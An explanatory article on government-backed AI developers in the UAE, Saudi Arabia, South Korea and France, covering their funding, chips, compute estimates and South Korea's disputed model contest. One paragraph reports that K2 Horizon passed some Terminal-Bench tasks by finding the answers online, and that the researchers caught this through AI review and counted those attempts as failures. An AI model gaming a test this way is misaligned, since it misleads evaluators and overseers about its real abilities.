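# State-backed AI developers outside the United States and China

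## What a state-backed AI developer is

A state-backed AI developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models and depends on a government for ownership, money, computing power or direction. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, and several other governments want developers of their own. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), runs a research institute that publishes models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain. South Korea holds a contest among its technology firms, while Japan, India and some European states offer subsidies, shared computers or investment. Officials often call the results "sovereign" AI, a word whose meaning people dispute. They also speak of national champions, which are domestic organisations that a government favours to help them compete internationally.

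### Models, weights and chips

Most of these developers work on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, such as web text, books and computer code, so that people can adapt them to many tasks. Training adjusts a model's parameters, or "weights", which are the numbers that determine its output for a given input.

The models these developers build vary widely in size. Falcon-Emirati, a model for the Emirati dialect of Arabic from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), has 7 billion parameters, according to Al-Ittihad's *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Mistral Large 4, which the Paris start-up Mistral launched in the same month, has 1 trillion. Models this large use only some of their parameters in each step of producing an answer. Large 4 uses 49 billion, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk',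 a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). This reduces the amount of calculation, but whoever runs the model must still hold all the parameters in memory. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 takes up a terabyte. A current data-centre chip such as Nvidia's B200 has less than a fifth of that, so Large 4 needs at least six of them, whereas Falcon-Emirati would fit on a good laptop.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so anyone can download and run it. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can cut them off. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral pitches Large 4 to businesses that worry about being cut off. Publishing the weights does not make a model fully open, because the licence may restrict what users do (Mistral planned its own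 licence for Large 4) and outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone what data the developer used. In September 2026, an Abu Dhabi institute called IFM published six models, the K2 Horizon series, together with their training data and code, according to *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (Reuters, 2026). Outsiders can inspect that training and could in principle repeat it if they had the chips.

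The chips in question are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do a great many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those that AI developers use. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written FLOP. Developers seldom publish the figure, but the hardware allows a fair estimate. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, meaning from randomly set parameters and not from another developer's trained model. This took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, Franzen reported. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds. A GPU of this type has an advertised peak of around 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and if the run achieved 40 percent of the peak, each chip did about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Then:

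4,000 chips × 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Mistral may have used lower-precision arithmetic, which runs faster. When it published the weights, Mistral also said it had given the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, between the preview and the release. Still, the estimate shows why governments talk so much about chips. It depends mainly on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, and a ministry with a deadline has little control over how long they run.

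The frontier is the level of the most capable models available at a given date. Because it moves, it is hard to use as a target in a plan. When South Korea launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, it aimed for at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). After the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, the government acknowledged that the landscape had changed dramatically. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

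Companies use the word "frontier" more loosely. Mistral describes itself as leading the "open frontier", a claim only about open-weight models. Along with the weights of Large 4, Mistral published the results of blind comparisons on coding tasks. Graders preferred Large 4's answers to those of three Chinese open-weight models, but they preferred the answers of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed American model, to Large 4's 78 percent of the time.

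### Four ways to back a developer

A government can own a developer, pay it, supply its computing power or set its goals. Many cases combine two or more of these.

Ownership means the state holds the shares or the developer is part of a public body. The owner appoints the developer's leaders. It can also cover the developer's losses for as long as it chooses, so the developer can work for years without paying customers.

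Payment covers grants, contracts and the purchase of shares. Shares make the state a part-owner, with a claim on future profits and, if the stake is large enough, influence over decisions. A grant leaves it with no financial claim once the developer has spent the money. South Korea is moving from grants towards shares. The government has earmarked 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) as equity for a new frontier AI project in 2027, and participating companies must match it with private money. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government chose equity so that it can share the returns with the public.

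A state can supply computing power by buying or renting GPUs and letting the developer use them. In the second half of 2026, each of the three teams left in the Korean contest gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. An official estimated that renting that many for six months would cost about 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). Each team's allowance comes to about 6,000 chip-months. Mistral used about 8,000 chip-months on chips of the same generation for one training run, and a Korean team without its own GPUs must also use its allowance for experiments and failed attempts. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung acknowledged to reporters in October that providing GPUs in batches of 1,000 makes it hard to keep up with frontier models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). Of the 4.7 trillion won for the new frontier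 AI project, 3.9 trillion would go toward 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

Setting goals is the least visible form and can be the strongest. In August 2026 the Korean science ministry dropped the start-up Motif Technologies from the contest. According to the ministry, Motif's model had the highest score of any from outside the United States and China on a global benchmark, and ranked tenth in the world. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points. Expert and user assessments made up the other 60, and Motif did somewhat worse than its rivals on usability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry did not need shares in Motif to make that decision, because it had written the scoring rules and controlled the next batch of GPUs.

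These forms differ partly because governments start with different resources. Abu Dhabi and Riyadh had large investment funds and few private AI companies, so founding or buying into a developer was the obvious course. South Korea already had LG, SK Telecom and a handful of capable start-ups, but those companies did not have enough chips.

A state's influence over a developer depends only loosely on how much money it provides. A ministry that lends chips for six months and then reviews the borrower may have spent less than a public fund with a small stake, but it can have more influence because the fund is one of many shareholders. A state can also own a university outright and let its researchers choose their own problems.

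### Where the definition strains

A reasonable test of whether a developer "depends" on a government is whether it could keep training models of the same kind if the government withdrew its support. A broader definition that included every AI company that sells something to a government would cover too many companies to be useful. Four cases show how far this test applies.

TII is easy to classify by ownership but unusual in other respects. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) describes it as the applied-research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. It is therefore a laboratory rather than a company, but it would not exist without the state.

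G42, also in Abu Dhabi, is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, so the state directs it regardless of who owns its shares. It looks private because it has American shareholders, including Microsoft.

SK Telecom is a listed mobile operator that would easily survive losing the ministry's GPUs. It counts as state-backed only for its A.X K2 project, which depends on that support. The 688-billion-parameter model is the company's entry for the second round of the state contest, according to 안 (2026), in *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨*.

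Mistral is the weakest case of a state-backed developer. It markets its models to public institutions, and public investors joined the €3 billion round it announced in September 2026: the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, describes as the European Commission's. But Samsung led the round, and most of the investors named in Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* are private. The announcement does not give the amount each investor contributed. Mistral could probably continue without the public money, so "national champion" fits it better than "state-backed" does. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, questions even that label, asking how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital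 when its investors include American, Asian and Gulf ones.

The table below compares the main developers. The last column gives the model family for G42 and Humain because neither mainly publishes models. TII's entry is its newest release, a specialised model rather than a flagship in the usual sense. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) reports that K2 Horizon comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The three Korean models are the ones the teams submitted for the August 2026 decision. Japan and India have no row because both spread their support over many firms.

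| Developer | Country | Form of backing | Mandate | Latest flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII | UAE | Ownership, money, goals | Applied research, Arabic models | Falcon family; newest is Falcon-Emirati (October 2026) |
| MBZUAI | UAE | Ownership, money | Fully open research models | K2 Horizon (September 2026) |
| G42 | UAE | Direction through its chairman; part-ownership | Data centres, AI services | Jais family |
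| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Ownership, money, goals | Data centres, Arabic models | ALLaM family |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | Computing power, goals | National foundation model | K-EXAONE 2.0 |
| SK Telecom | South Korea | Computing power, goals | National foundation model | A.X K2 |
| Upstage | South Korea | Computing power, goals | National foundation model | Solar Open2 |
| Mistral | France | Minority public investment | Commercial; European open-weight models | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) |

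Ryu's target for the 4.7 trillion won is a model that comes close to the best Chinese models that anyone can already download, which raises the question of what a state gains from backing a developer. 안 reported that Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies.

Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, and the Korean teams answer to a Korean ministry, but both still depend on Nvidia's chips. The US government uses export licences to control where many of those chips may go.

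It is also unclear who checks that the models are safe when the government, which would normally inspect them, owns the developer, funds it or buys from it. In South Korea, the ministry that lends the GPUs also runs the evaluation. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing by developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it released the weights of Large 4, because no one can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

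## State ownership in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

A government that owns an AI developer can act through a board that approves the budget, so it does not need a contract with the developer. This is quicker than the Korean arrangement, where a team must requalify for its chips every six months, but no outside body judges the results before the next payment.

The Abu Dhabi and Saudi governments run some of their AI developers as public research bodies, which are funded by the government and have no profits to pay out. Others are companies partly or wholly owned by a sovereign wealth fund, which wants its shares to gain value. This difference largely explains which organisations in the Gulf train models and which build data centres.

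A few people in Abu Dhabi connect the two groups. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the UAE's president, chairs both G42 and the investment firm MGX. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) identifies Khaldoon Al Mubarak as chief executive of the wealth fund Mubadala and vice chair of MGX. He also chairs the trustees of MBZUAI. Owners this closely connected can probably agree on priorities without publishing them, so their spending is a better guide to those priorities than their mission statements.

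### TII and the Falcon models

Abu Dhabi set up the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and its parent, the Advanced Technology Research Council, in 2020. Faisal Al Bannai, the council's secretary general, also advises the UAE's president. TII works on cryptography, quantum computing and robotics as well as AI. In 2024 the council committed $300 million to a foundation for open-source work on TII's Falcon models.

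*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) documents the first three Falcon models, which had 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters. Developers at the time often mixed web text with curated sources such as books and research papers. In tests on small models, TII's researchers found that web text alone could outperform curated collections, and that adding curated data to good web data could make models worse. They therefore built their training set mainly from web pages.

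TII trained the largest model, Falcon-180B, on 3.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It used up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which it rented from Amazon's cloud. In TII's comparisons the model came close to PaLM 2 Large, then Google's best. The two smaller models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use, while Falcon-180B had a licence of TII's own that restricted companies from selling access to it. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

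6 × 180 × 10⁹ parameters × 3.5 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That was a large training run for 2023, and Abu Dhabi did it on chips it didn't own. TII then turned to smaller models. Falcon 2, released in 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, released in 2025, had 34 billion.

The later models compete on efficiency. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes a reasoning model of 7.59 billion parameters that combines two ways of handling text. Attention, the standard method, compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the model must keep data on every token in memory. A state-space component instead keeps a fixed-size running summary. Falcon-H1R uses both in each of its 44 layers, so it needs little attention. Based on the published dimensions, it stores about 22,500 numbers per token for attention, compared with about 73,700 for Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of similar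 size.

The saving matters most when a model writes long answers for many users at once. On Nvidia H100 GPUs, Falcon-H1R produced 20 to 100 percent more text per second than Qwen3-8B at the larger batch sizes. The low running cost of such a model suits a ministry or hospital with a modest server.

TII's October 2026 releases are even more local. Al Bayan reported that TII announced three models that month, led by Falcon-Emirati. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) presents the model as one that learns the culture as well as the dialect. *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) announced a speech-recognition model a day later. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to build a model for Emirati Arabic, so this work probably needs a public owner. It is also far less ambitious than Falcon-180B.

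### MBZUAI and the K2 models

The larger training runs have moved to MBZUAI, a graduate university for AI teaching and research that Abu Dhabi founded in 2019 and funds. According to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026), the university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) dates from May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, is also the university's president. The K2 series includes K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model built on a Chinese base model, and K2-V2, which the institute trained itself.

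*K2-Horizon* (2026), the unusually detailed technical report on the newest series, describes a flagship model with about 376 billion parameters in 61 layers. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design. In all but the first three layers, a router picks 8 of 192 small sub-networks ("experts") for each token, and one additional expert always runs. The model therefore uses about 23.6 billion parameters, or 6 percent of the total, for each token.

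The institute first pre-trained the flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens, teaching it to predict the next token. It then used another 1.9 trillion, more carefully chosen, to extend the length of text the model can handle from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Next, the researchers made five copies and used reinforcement learning to specialise each in one area, such as search or scientific reasoning. They merged the copies by combining their weights, which took a few minutes, and finished by training the merged model on worked examples.

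All of this ran on servers with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs each. The training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, kept jumping, and engineers rewound the flagship's pre-training to an earlier checkpoint 40 times. At one point the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before engineers went back to an earlier one. Commercial developers rarely publish such details, which are useful to anyone planning a run of similar size.

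The report does not give the number of GPUs, but the rule of thumb gives the compute:

6 × 23.6 × 10⁹ active parameters × 17 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2026 flagship took less compute to train than Falcon-180B did in 2023 because it uses so few of its parameters for each token. The series also includes a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token and took nearly twice as much compute as the flagship. Training all six models took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, less than half the estimate for Mistral Large 4.

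The results are good for that budget. In the institute's own tests against four other open-weight models, the flagship came first on two benchmarks and second on eight. It scored 65.3 percent on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of multi-step work with software tools, while GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with twice as many parameters, scored 59.9 percent. It trailed GLM-5.2 on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, by 8.6 percent to 20.9 percent.

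The researchers also checked for cheating on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests a model on command-line tasks. They had another AI model review K2 Horizon's 500 passing attempts, and it flagged 24, including some in which K2 Horizon had found the answers online. Counting all 24 as failures lowers K2 Horizon's score from 70.2 to 66.9 percent.

Outside testing confirms the improvement over K2-V2. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the flagship a score of 47 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That is 30 points above K2-V2.

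The models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Xing told Reuters that he wanted to set a reference point for truly open releases, but the institute released the materials in stages. The day after the launch, Cornelißen could not open the main training datasets, and the institute promised in the flagship model's documentation to release that model's data and training code later. By November, *K2-Horizon* listed 21.6 terabytes of published pre-training data. For the later training stages, the institute released programs that users have to run themselves to generate the data.

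Cornelißen also noticed that the models' documentation lists English as the only supported language, except for the smallest model, for which it also lists Chinese. The pre-training text includes other languages, but the documentation does not list Arabic as supported for the Emirati state's most capable public model. MBZUAI seems to intend the models for AI researchers worldwide and to leave Arabic to others.

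### G42 and MGX

G42, founded in 2018, has done some of that Arabic work. Its shareholders include Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for its stake in April 2024 and took a board seat. G42 has reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, because its access to chips depends on US permission.

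G42's Jais models began in 2023 with a 13-billion-parameter model for Arabic and English. G42's subsidiary Inception built it with Cerebras, a Californian company that makes unusually large AI chips, and the university MBZUAI, which supplied much of the research. They trained it on a supercomputer that Cerebras had built for G42.

G42's link with Cerebras always involved hardware as well as investment. A G42 affiliate bought 1 percent of the chipmaker for $40 million in 2021. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) reports that G42 no longer appeared among the investors by December 2025 but was still Cerebras's biggest customer.

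G42 now mostly builds computing capacity. The UAE–US AI Campus, which the two governments announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, is to draw 5 gigawatts, a little less than the output of the UAE's four nuclear reactors. One gigawatt is for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, with MGX, Oracle and the Japanese group SoftBank as partners. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first chip deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of the Stargate portion online.

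G42 wants American firms to rent the rest. In September 2025 it was talking to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI but had signed none of them, Semafor reported. Its pitch to them is that about 2.9 billion people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE. G42 was also preparing "digital embassies", which, like the rentals, do not require it to have a good model. They would let foreign governments keep their data in the UAE as protection against disasters or cybercrime at home.

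The company has also agreed to deploy a supercomputer with Cerebras chips in India (Ghosh, 2026, *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*). The agreement challenges American dominance only in part, because an Indian user of the machine would depend less on an American cloud company but would still rely on American chips.

MGX is even further from model training because it only invests. Mubadala and G42 founded it in 2024. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX raised $49 billion through one fund and is targeting more than $100 billion in assets, from chips to applications. It has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, so Abu Dhabi owns small stakes in companies whose models compete with Falcon and K2.

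### Humain

Saudi Arabia has gathered the same activities in one company, Humain, which its Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both Humain and the fund. Humain's mandate covers data centres, cloud services, models and applications.

Since November 2026, PIF has held 51 percent of Humain and the oil company Aramco 49 percent. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and AI assets, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026) traces the deal to a preliminary agreement of October 2025 to pool the two owners' AI operations in Humain. Humain remains almost entirely state-owned, because the Saudi state and PIF own all but a few percent of Aramco. Humain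 gains cash and a large customer, since Aramco plans to use its services in oil and gas operations.

Humain's ALLaM models work in Arabic and English. The government's data and AI authority, SDAIA, developed the first of them before Humain existed. Humain had taken over the models by August 2025, when a version with 34 billion parameters went into Humain Chat, a consumer chatbot. G42 had similarly drawn on an outside institution by borrowing researchers from a university.

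Humain has expanded its capacity and partnerships. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Amazon's cloud division and xAI among its partners, and reports that its products now include computers. In September 2025 Humain was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, and it has since raised that target to 3 gigawatts.

### Training models or renting out chips

Gulf governments say they want non-oil income, influence abroad and a financial return from these investments. The financial case is clearest for data centres, which earn rent as soon as tenants move in, whereas an open-weight model earns nothing by itself. Humain's chief executive told Semafor in 2025 that the company's existing sites and those under construction had sold out.

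The size of the projects also pushes the companies toward rich tenants. TNW puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt Stargate site at $30 billion. At that rate, Humain's 3 gigawatts would cost $90 billion, about 35 times the cash from Aramco. Humain will have to borrow most of that, and lenders like long leases with such tenants. An early step was the $667 million in financing reported in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

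Rent from data centers carries risks. AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones appear, the US can stop selling new ones, and Iran has threatened the Stargate site. An owner worried about those risks might prefer to develop skills, which are harder to cut off.

Diversification is a fairly weak argument for data centres, because they turn cheap energy into exports, which is roughly what the Gulf does already, and need few staff once they are running. Training models gives a country people who know how to do it and who can start companies or advise ministries. But a country can get most of that benefit from training models of K2 Horizon's class, and it is not obvious what the Emirati economy would gain from closing the remaining gap to the frontier.

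A state could gain influence by hosting infrastructure or by releasing models. When OpenAI and Microsoft depend on power and land in Abu Dhabi, the US government has a reason to care about Abu Dhabi's security, and so does a country that keeps its records in a digital embassy there. Models can also spread influence if people abroad build on them. Cornelißen counted between 151 and 220 downloads for each K2 Horizon model on the day after release. That is too early to judge its adoption, but a model with many free rivals has to be among the best to win a following, so influence is the one aim that seems to favour building frontier models.

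These states can afford to train their own models. At 40 percent of peak speed, training all six K2 Horizon models would take a little over 6 million GPU-hours on H200s, or about $16 million at a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. That estimate excludes salaries, experiments, discarded runs and the cost of generating training text. Even five times that amount, to allow for these expenses, would be about 3 percent of what Aramco is putting into Humain this year.

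If the campus goes to plan, chips will not be the obstacle for much longer either. If each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate would run about 80,000 chips, twenty times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. In principle, they could repeat all the computation used to train K2 Horizon in under a day and a half, but they are for OpenAI. G42 and Humain give up rental income on every chip they keep for their own training, and a frontier run would need a great many chips for months, with no assurance that anyone would pay for the result.

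The owners' aims therefore seem to favour roughly their current spending, with most of the money going to computing capacity, some to shares in American developers, and a small part to research institutes that train good open models. Empty data centres could lead the owners to train more models, because using idle chips costs little. Humain is preparing for a stock-market listing, though it has set no date or size for the offering. A listing would favour renting out capacity instead, because new shareholders would care much more about rental income than about Saudi Arabia's standing in AI research.

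## Selection by competition in South Korea

The South Korean government owns none of the companies that build its national models. It lends them chips, gives them data, compares their models every six months or so and drops the weakest. It can therefore start without knowing which company is best and, in theory, shift the chips to stronger teams as results come in. Both rounds so far have ended in disputes, and the government is now preparing a second, much larger programme that works differently.

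### How the contest works

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the national foundation model project in June 2025 and picked five teams, each a group of organisations led by one company. The lead companies were LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud (part of the country's main search company) and NC AI (an offshoot of a games publisher).

*정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) describes a competition in which the ministry gives teams GPUs and data for a fixed period, evaluates their models, eliminates a team, and repeats the process with those that remain. After three evaluations, two finalists remain and keep their support until the end of 2027. The third period began in September 2026 and runs to the end of January 2027, and the ministry intends to name the finalists in mid-February.

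The 95 percent target refers to the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, so it rises with every new release. Whether a model meets it also depends on the test used. A mediocre model may reach 95 percent of the leader's score on an easy test where the leader scores 98, but only half the leader's score on a hard one. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung has since called the standard vague, and says the ministry is discussing more concrete goals for its new programme with experts.

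### How Motif joined

The ministry held its first evaluation in January 2026 and removed two teams instead of one. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud did better but broke the project's rule on independence, because its model reused a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen.

This left a place empty, and the ministry held an additional selection to fill it. Motif Technologies, a small research-heavy start-up, won the place in February. The extra selection was not in the original rules and drew criticism at the time, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). Motif had about half a year to produce a model for the August evaluation, while its three rivals had been in the project for a year.

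### The August 2026 evaluation

Motif's entry, Motif 3, competed against models from three rivals. Experts could award up to 35 of the 60 points that did not depend on benchmarks, and users could award up to 25.

Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 15 from tests by South Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA). Ten experts awarded the 35 expert points. Five were from universities, three from industry and two from research institutes. Professional users awarded 15 of the user points, and members of the public awarded the other 10. About 1,400 people applied for the public panel, 안 reported. Of the 200 people the ministry drew at random, 185 took part. The ministry removed those with conflicts of interest, and some others did not submit answers.

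On 18 August the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced. It gave average scores and the gaps between first and last place but withheld individual scores. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that officials praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, and SK Telecom's for mathematics, Korean and large-scale commercial use. Upstage gained from its links with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI.

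The table combines those figures with the scores that Motif later got the ministry to release.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between first and last | Motif's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 24.6 (first) |
| Expert assessments | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 | 27.1 (last) |
| User evaluations | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 14.1 (last) |
| Total | 100 | 68.8 | 4.8 | 65.8 (last) |

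SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points, followed by Upstage with 69.9 and LG AI Research with 69.0. Motif fell 3.2 points short of qualifying.

### The Motif dispute

The team behind Motif 3 was dropped even though its model scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. The decision was hard to explain because the contest had begun with the aim of matching the world's best models.

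Motif initially accepted the decision but filed an objection nine days later. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) attributes the reversal partly to Motif's commercial plans, since a government verdict of poor usability could put off customers. Motif said it was not trying to get back into the contest. It asked for every team's detailed scores, the reason for giving the global benchmark 25 points, the experts' criteria, and an explanation of how the user tests worked, particularly whether users had known whose model they were testing.

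The ministry had withheld the scores because it feared harming the companies. It relented on the evening of 27 August, the day Motif announced its objection, after the other teams agreed to publication, according to *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위* (선, 2026).

The ministry did not change the scoring weights. It said the project valued practical use as well as performance, that it had raised the usability part of the expert assessment from 10 points to 15, and that the participating companies had agreed to the criteria before it published them. It promised a final decision on the objection within 15 days. The elimination stood, and the third period began in September with the other three teams.

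One of Motif's complaints looks stronger than it is. The company objected that the formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. But an index that runs to 100 and counts for 25 points will shrink every gap to a quarter of its size:

47.4 × 25/100 ≈ 11.9 points for Motif

31 × 25/100 ≈ 7.8 points for LG AI Research

The ministry therefore seems only to have applied the weight to the index scores, and the disagreement is about how large that weight should have been. If the index had counted for about 38 points, with everything else scaled down in proportion, Motif would have overtaken LG and stayed in the competition.

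A weight that high would be difficult to defend. In his column *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, 이승현 (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, considers 20 to 30 percent reasonable for an outside index, and Motif loses anywhere in that range. He points out that the index tests models only on English text, and that Motif came last on the NIA's tests. Motif's score there was 12.7 out of 15, not far below the average of about 13.2 that the published figures imply for the others. He also warns that if one index decided the contest, every team would train for it, and public money would be spent on raising scores on a San Francisco company's leaderboard.

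Some suspected that Motif had already trained its model specifically to raise its score on the index, because it had bought a related dataset. Motif denied this. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to look into such complaints, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, so the ministry left the matter out of its scoring.

Motif's question about the user tests is harder to dismiss. It scored 14.1 out of 25, while its three rivals averaged almost 19, a gap larger than the margin by which it was eliminated. LG and SK Telecom are household names in South Korea, unlike Motif. If the testers knew which company had made each model, their familiarity with Motif's rivals could have led to its elimination. In its reply, as Lee reports it, the ministry defended the 25 points for users without saying whether the tests were blind. Ryu said that the public panel's 10 points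 had not changed the outcome, but this doesn't rule out an effect from the professional users, who gave Motif 8.4 points out of 15.

Even 이승현, who mostly defends the ministry, thinks ten experts' written opinions are too weak a basis for 35 points, because nobody can reproduce their reasoning. He would keep usability in the evaluation but measure it by how often a model completes set tasks. That seems right. Calling software tools reliably, following instructions through a long job and recovering from errors are technical abilities, and a contest could test them much as it tests mathematics.

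Another columnist, 안광섭 (2026), made a different criticism in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*. He had argued before the result that the evaluation should measure how useful the models were in practice. Afterwards he wrote that there would have been an outcry whichever team had been eliminated, because the government had never settled what kind of project it was running. If it was looking for the strongest Korean model, it should probably have kept Motif, but if it wanted to get Korean models into offices and factories, it had reasonable grounds to prefer the other three. The ministry had described the project in both ways.

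### The frontier programme

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, began publicly questioning the format on the day Motif announced its objection. He asked whether rules drawn up a year and a half earlier still made sense when the technology changed every three to six months. A month later, he responded to reports that the ministry might cancel the final evaluation by promising on Facebook that the contest would continue. He added that South Korea must also pursue frontier AI.

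The resulting policy has two tracks. The contest continues, with more emphasis on adapting its models to particular industries, while a separate programme aims to build a much stronger general model. The 4.7 trillion won of state equity is for the separate programme.

The September budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for the 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The hardware budget comes to 385 million won per chip, or about $285,000. That would rent one of the contest's B200 chips for almost five years at the ministry's estimate of rental costs, so the hardware budget presumably also covers servers, networking and other equipment.

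The data budget is about $590 per million tokens. MBZUAI pre-trained its K2 Horizon flagship on 15 times as many tokens, but much of that data came from the web at little cost per token. The Korean budget must be meant for scarcer data, such as material written or checked by specialists.

The size of the matching private investment is unclear. Ryu has spoken of a "corresponding" amount, which suggests about 5 trillion won. At a parliamentary audit in October, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the private share at 11 trillion won and the whole programme at 16 trillion won (about $12 billion). The state-run Korea Development Bank must also review the investment, Ahn reported, and the ministry has not decided whether to allow foreign investors.

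안 reported that, with the extra money, Ryu aimed to come close to the top Chinese open-weight models, a more modest target than the contest's 95 percent. *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) describes a noticeably more ambitious aim, to surpass the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Both accounts appeared on the same day and drew on the same briefing, so the ministry had probably not fixed the target. It said it had not settled most of the other details, including who could apply and whether it would set up a special company to build the model.

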